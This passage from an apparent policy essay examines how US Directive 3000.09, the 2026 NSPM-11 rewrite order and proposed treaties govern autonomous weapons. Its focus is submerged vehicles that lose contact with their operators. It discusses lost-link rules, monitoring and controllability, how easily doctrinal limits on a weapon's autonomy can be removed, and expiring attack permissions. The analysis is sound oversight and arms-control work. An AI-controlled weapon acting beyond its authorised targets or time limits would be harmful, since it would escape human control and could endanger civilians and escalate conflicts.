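| Attacks only a target that an operator selected before departure | Yes, as semi-autonomous | Not required |
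| Defends a vessel under an operator's supervision | Doubtful, because the operator cannot step in | Not required if it qualifies |
| Jams equipment without lethal or kinetic force | Yes, as autonomous | Not required |
| Selects its own targets and uses lethal force | Yes, as autonomous | Required twice |

The directive also requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A vehicle that is out of contact can only break off, so it has to detect for itself that it has reached a limit. As with other onboard limits, this is easier for time than for area.

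The directive does not apply to mines, nor does it define them. A vehicle that settles on the seabed and waits for a ship would look much like a mine, so a developer might try to avoid senior review by calling it one. A revised directive could prevent this by covering any weapon that moves to its position under its own control.

### The 2012 rule for a lost link

The first version of the policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. An armed boat could continue towards the ship its operator had chosen, but it could not switch to another.

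The 2023 version has no such rule. It mentions "communications degradation" only in its definition of failure, which lists it among possible causes such as jamming and coding errors. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures to acceptable levels, but the directive does not prescribe what a weapon should do when its link fails.

The change is small in one respect. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when it lost contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would still need senior review if it used lethal force. Senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the 2012 rule, so that rule was not an absolute ban. Experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the revision clarified the policy without imposing major new limits.

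The 2012 rule made designers plan for a lost link, whereas the 2023 exemption depends on the modes in which the military intends a weapon to operate. The difference matters most for supervised weapons. In 2012 their exemption covered only the defence of crewed platforms and bases. In 2023 the Pentagon extended it to uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which are much more likely to lose contact with their operators during an attack.

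Suppose a USV is shooting down incoming drones under remote supervision when an enemy jams its link. The directive describes a supervised weapon as one designed to let an operator intervene. Jamming doesn't change the vessel's design, so it may still be classified as supervised even though no operator can intervene. The Pentagon could close this gap with one sentence specifying which defensive actions may continue without a link, and for how long.

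The 2012 rule would still be a good starting point for a submerged weapon. It does not require constant contact, because a person can select the target before departure, and it limits the vehicle to that selection when the operator is out of contact.

However, the selection has to be narrow. The 2023 directive accepts "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as a specific target group, but not a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

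The problem is worse at sea when a weapon travels slowly. After 20 minutes, ships moving at 15 knots can be anywhere within about 9 km of their last known position, an area of about 270 square kilometres. After six hours they can be anywhere within 167 km, an area more than 300 times as large. A weapon that searches all of it for "the flotilla" does most of the selecting, even though a person named the target.

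### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It also called for a classified annex.

NSPM-11 is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed.

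Taken literally, this would rule out an AI-controlled weapon on a three-week silent voyage, because nobody could monitor or correct it between contacts. The Pentagon could instead accept control before departure and at scheduled contacts, with an onboard monitor enforcing the limits in between. That control would be much weaker, and a new directive should specify which kind it requires.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), dated 23 September, still linked to the 2023 text as the current policy. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027, but did not mention a revised directive. The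 Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. No public text yet shows whether it will restore the 2012 rule, replace it or let each weapon's designers decide how the weapon responds to lost communications.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the timetable a week after the order. His letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that weakening the safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. The United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an incident, which gives adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon fielded too quickly. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that risk and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory.

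This is a strong argument for keeping demanding tests, particularly under water. If an aerial drone has a working link, an operator who sees something suspicious can call off its attack. If an adversary deceives a submerged weapon, the deception may go unnoticed until a ship has sunk. But Gallego was writing about risks that a revision might create, before any revised text existed. A fast rewrite could in principle add a lost-link rule as easily as remove a test.

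Wood and Hamilton explain that cutting paperwork would not make review quick, because a small change in training data can alter how a machine-learning model behaves, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review can proceed alongside development. The advisers could catch a design that has no safe response to a lost link before the company builds it. This arrangement would not shorten the sea trials needed to measure how well a submerged weapon identifies ships.

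A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would write appropriate human judgment into law and require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. A submerged weapon could comply only if "consistently" meant at every scheduled contact. If the sponsors intend to ban such weapons, it would be better to do so explicitly. Otherwise, the bill needs a separate standard for weapons designed to operate out of contact.

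### Weapons that could act alone but may not

Just Security points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its main example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can recognise and track targets by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice in which the operator decides whether to attack each target, a deliberate limit on the drone's autonomy.

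Commanders have the most reason to drop a limit that requires an operator's consent when the link fails. Asking takes a few seconds over a good link, but without a link the weapon can't attack at all, so a commander who obeys the policy loses the mission. Whether the limit stays in place depends partly on how hard it is to remove.

| Form of the limit | What someone must do to remove it |
|---|---|
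| The weapon has no software for selecting targets | Develop, test and install new software |
| The software is present, but a separate monitor blocks it | Change the monitor |
| The software is ready to use, but doctrine forbids it | Change or disregard an order |

The last kind is fragile because a commander could lift it during a crisis without changing the weapon. The directive tries to prevent this by barring commanders from using or modifying a weapon in a way that would require senior review unless they get approval through that review. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause expressly kept the legal review from being waived. The 2023 clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires a legal review.

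The directive is also ambiguous about weapons with an autonomous mode that nobody plans to use. Its main text requires senior approval for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but its flow chart exempts those the military intends to use only in semi-autonomous mode. Following the main text is safer, because the autonomous software will still be on board when the link fails and plans change.

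Written limits also depend on people following them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that some of the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its own guidelines. This is a reason to build the most important limits into the vehicle, though it does not show that anyone has broken Directive 3000.09.

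The manufacturer would be a poor choice to hold the key to such a limit, because NSPM-11 requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without federal approval. That policy followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. A government lock can be just as strong as a company's. For example, two officials from different offices might each have to approve any change, and the vehicle could log every change.

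Even a firm limit can be difficult to verify from outside. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya to attack convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputed this, saying that an operator is meant to carry out the precision strikes. Experts disagree about this case even though attacks on land may leave witnesses and wreckage, and they will have even less evidence after an attack under water.

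### Targeting software ashore

A person may also approve a target without really choosing it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, even though the software directing drones increasingly combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons.

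The proposal would matter for submerged vehicles because they receive much of their permission before departure. For example, software ashore might select a group of ships and list them in an AUV's orders, and the AUV might then attack only those ships. Under CSIS's definition, the software and the AUV would together count as an autonomous weapon, because no person selected the targets. Judged alone, the AUV might be called semi-autonomous, because the software selected the ships.

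It is less clear who chooses the targets when an officer approves the software's list. An officer with an hour and the original sensor data may well be choosing them, but one who approves 200 in ten minutes has only three seconds for each. The CSIS definition would not cover this, because a human has technically intervened. A revised directive could deal with it by requiring a record of what the officer saw and how long the decision took.

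Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 includes a related proposal to extend the directive to mission planning. The obvious objection to both proposals is that the senior reviewers could soon have far too much software to examine. Limiting the extension to software that chooses targets, and excluding software for fuel schedules and route planning, would avoid most of this problem.

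### The case for wider permission under water

CSIS also makes the strongest published case for letting uncrewed vehicles do more without a link. It calls the link their critical weakness because most drones crash or drift off course if jamming, distance or the curvature of the Earth cuts it. CSIS therefore wants vehicles that can find and identify targets and choose how to attack them. It adds that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

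The argument applies to drones in general, but especially to those under water. An AUV normally has no link to its operator, while an aerial drone normally has one that an enemy may cut. If the operator must approve each attack as it happens, the AUV can almost never attack without surfacing to get approval.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a study by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treated the difficulty of communicating under water as a reason for navies to want more autonomy. It also argued that the sea deserved more attention in a debate that had concentrated on land and air. The difficulty of communicating implies that people working on arms control can't simply assume that an operator is supervising a submerged weapon.

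Supporters of wider permission can also point to weapons that navies already accept. Crews cannot always recall a torpedo, and any ship may set off a traditional mine. A vehicle that could tell a warship from a ferry would be more discriminating than the mine. Open ocean also contains far fewer civilians than a city, so in some places a narrowly authorised weapon should endanger almost nobody but its target.

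This is a serious argument, but the comparison with mines also works against it. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine contact mines, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it, and an anchored mine must become harmless if it breaks loose. States must also warn shipping about minefields as soon as military needs allow, but a warning is less useful when the weapon can move. The treaty does not cover armed AUVs, but it shows that governments have long accepted a rule that a weapon loses its permission to do harm when people lose control of it.

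CSIS's evidence of urgency is less clear than its conclusion. CSIS first says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security is more careful, saying that the V2U can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. The V2U is an aerial drone, so reports about it are weak evidence of what a weapon could identify by sonar.

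The larger weakness is that the absence of a link makes waiting for permission riskier but does not make the software's decisions more accurate. CSIS recommends experimenting now, in training areas that the United States controls, and measuring where the systems fail. That is good advice even for people who oppose fielding the weapons, because it would produce evidence that both sides lack.

### Identification, civilian ships and escalation

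As in the cable inspection, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose 1,000 ships pass a submerged weapon and five of them are lawful targets. Its software recognises 95 percent of the targets and mistakes 1 percent of the other ships for targets. On average it will flag 4.75 lawful targets and 9.95 other ships, so about two-thirds of the ships it flags will not be lawful targets.

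To reduce that share to one in 20, the software could mistake only about one in 4,000 of the other ships. By the rule of three used earlier, demonstrating this rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 12,000 encounters without a mistake. Recorded sonar data could provide many of these encounters, but only if the recordings covered the same kinds of ships, waters and enemy deception. The error limit would be much less strict in an area that really has no civilian traffic.

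A submerged vehicle also can't use AIS broadcasts to check whether a ship is civilian unless it has an antenna above the water, and many fishing boats don't send them. An operator could load a traffic map before departure, but it would soon be out of date. Even if the vehicle correctly identifies a warship, attacking it could be unlawful if the crew has surrendered or is rescuing people from the water.

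AI may improve identification quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said this during the dispute in early 2026, and the models have advanced since. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon. A better general model would still need testing on the sensors and in the waters where the weapon would operate.

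Even a weapon that identifies its target correctly can escalate a conflict by attacking at the wrong time. If two governments agree to a ceasefire on the fifth day of a weapon's 21-day authorisation, it could still attack during the remaining 16 days. The government that sent it might be unable to stop it, and the other side would have little reason to believe the attack was unintended. If the target were a submarine carrying nuclear weapons, the consequences could be far worse than the loss of one vessel.

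Losing an uncrewed vehicle may sometimes lead to less escalation, as supporters could argue, because the government that lost it has no dead crew to avenge. This reasoning does not apply to a crewed ship that the vehicle attacks, because people on board could be killed.

A permission that expires quickly would reduce the danger. As with the lease on command described earlier, a navy could allow the vehicle to use force only until a set time unless it received a verified renewal. Without a renewal, the vehicle could still navigate and return home, but it could not attack. A vehicle at shallow depth might receive a renewal by very low frequency radio, even though it could not reply. However, an enemy could disarm the vehicle by blocking the signal, and a vehicle in deep water might miss it. The navy would have to accept some failed missions in return for being able to end the vehicle's permission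 after launch.

### A treaty and the UN talks

Human Rights Watch has campaigned against fully autonomous weapons since its report *Losing Humanity* (2012). It now wants governments to go beyond national policy and adopt a binding treaty. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and would regulate other autonomous weapons.

The history of Directive 3000.09 is one of the best arguments for a treaty. The Pentagon dropped its explicit lost-link rule in 2023, a deputy secretary can waive senior review, and a president ordered a rewrite in 90 days. The directive also binds only the United States, so an American promise not to let submerged weapons choose their own targets would not protect a merchant ship from another navy's weapon. A treaty would be harder to change and would apply to every state that joined.

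Even without perfect inspection, a treaty would give military lawyers a clear rule to apply and other governments a standard for judging an incident. Critics can rightly object that the states most likely to build these weapons may not join, and that nobody can inspect the software of a vehicle on patrol, but neither objection is decisive. The treaty would work best if it covered things that inspectors could examine in port, such as logs, expiry settings and the approval record.

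Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013. Disagreement over definitions has been one of the main obstacles, according to Just Security. Even close allies use different standards. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, American policy refers to "appropriate levels" of judgment, while British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context.

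In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a legally binding agreement by 2026 prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. Government experts were still discussing draft text in 2025, and Just Security judged in July 2026 that governments had made modest progress but had not achieved the agenda's main goals. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty, and the draft text does not restrict the weapons that navies deploy today.

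For submerged weapons, the most important part of any international rules will be when they require human control. If a person must be able to intervene at the moment of attack, the rules will prohibit almost any attack by a vehicle out of contact, including one on a target that an operator selected before departure. If control before departure is enough, the protection will depend on how narrow the order must be. A rule that let a commander authorise attacks on "enemy warships" across an ocean for a month would permit nearly everything that Human Rights Watch opposes. Requiring a named target, a small area and an authorisation lasting hours would leave much less for the vehicle to decide, and would be close to what the Pentagon required of semi-autonomous weapons in 2012.
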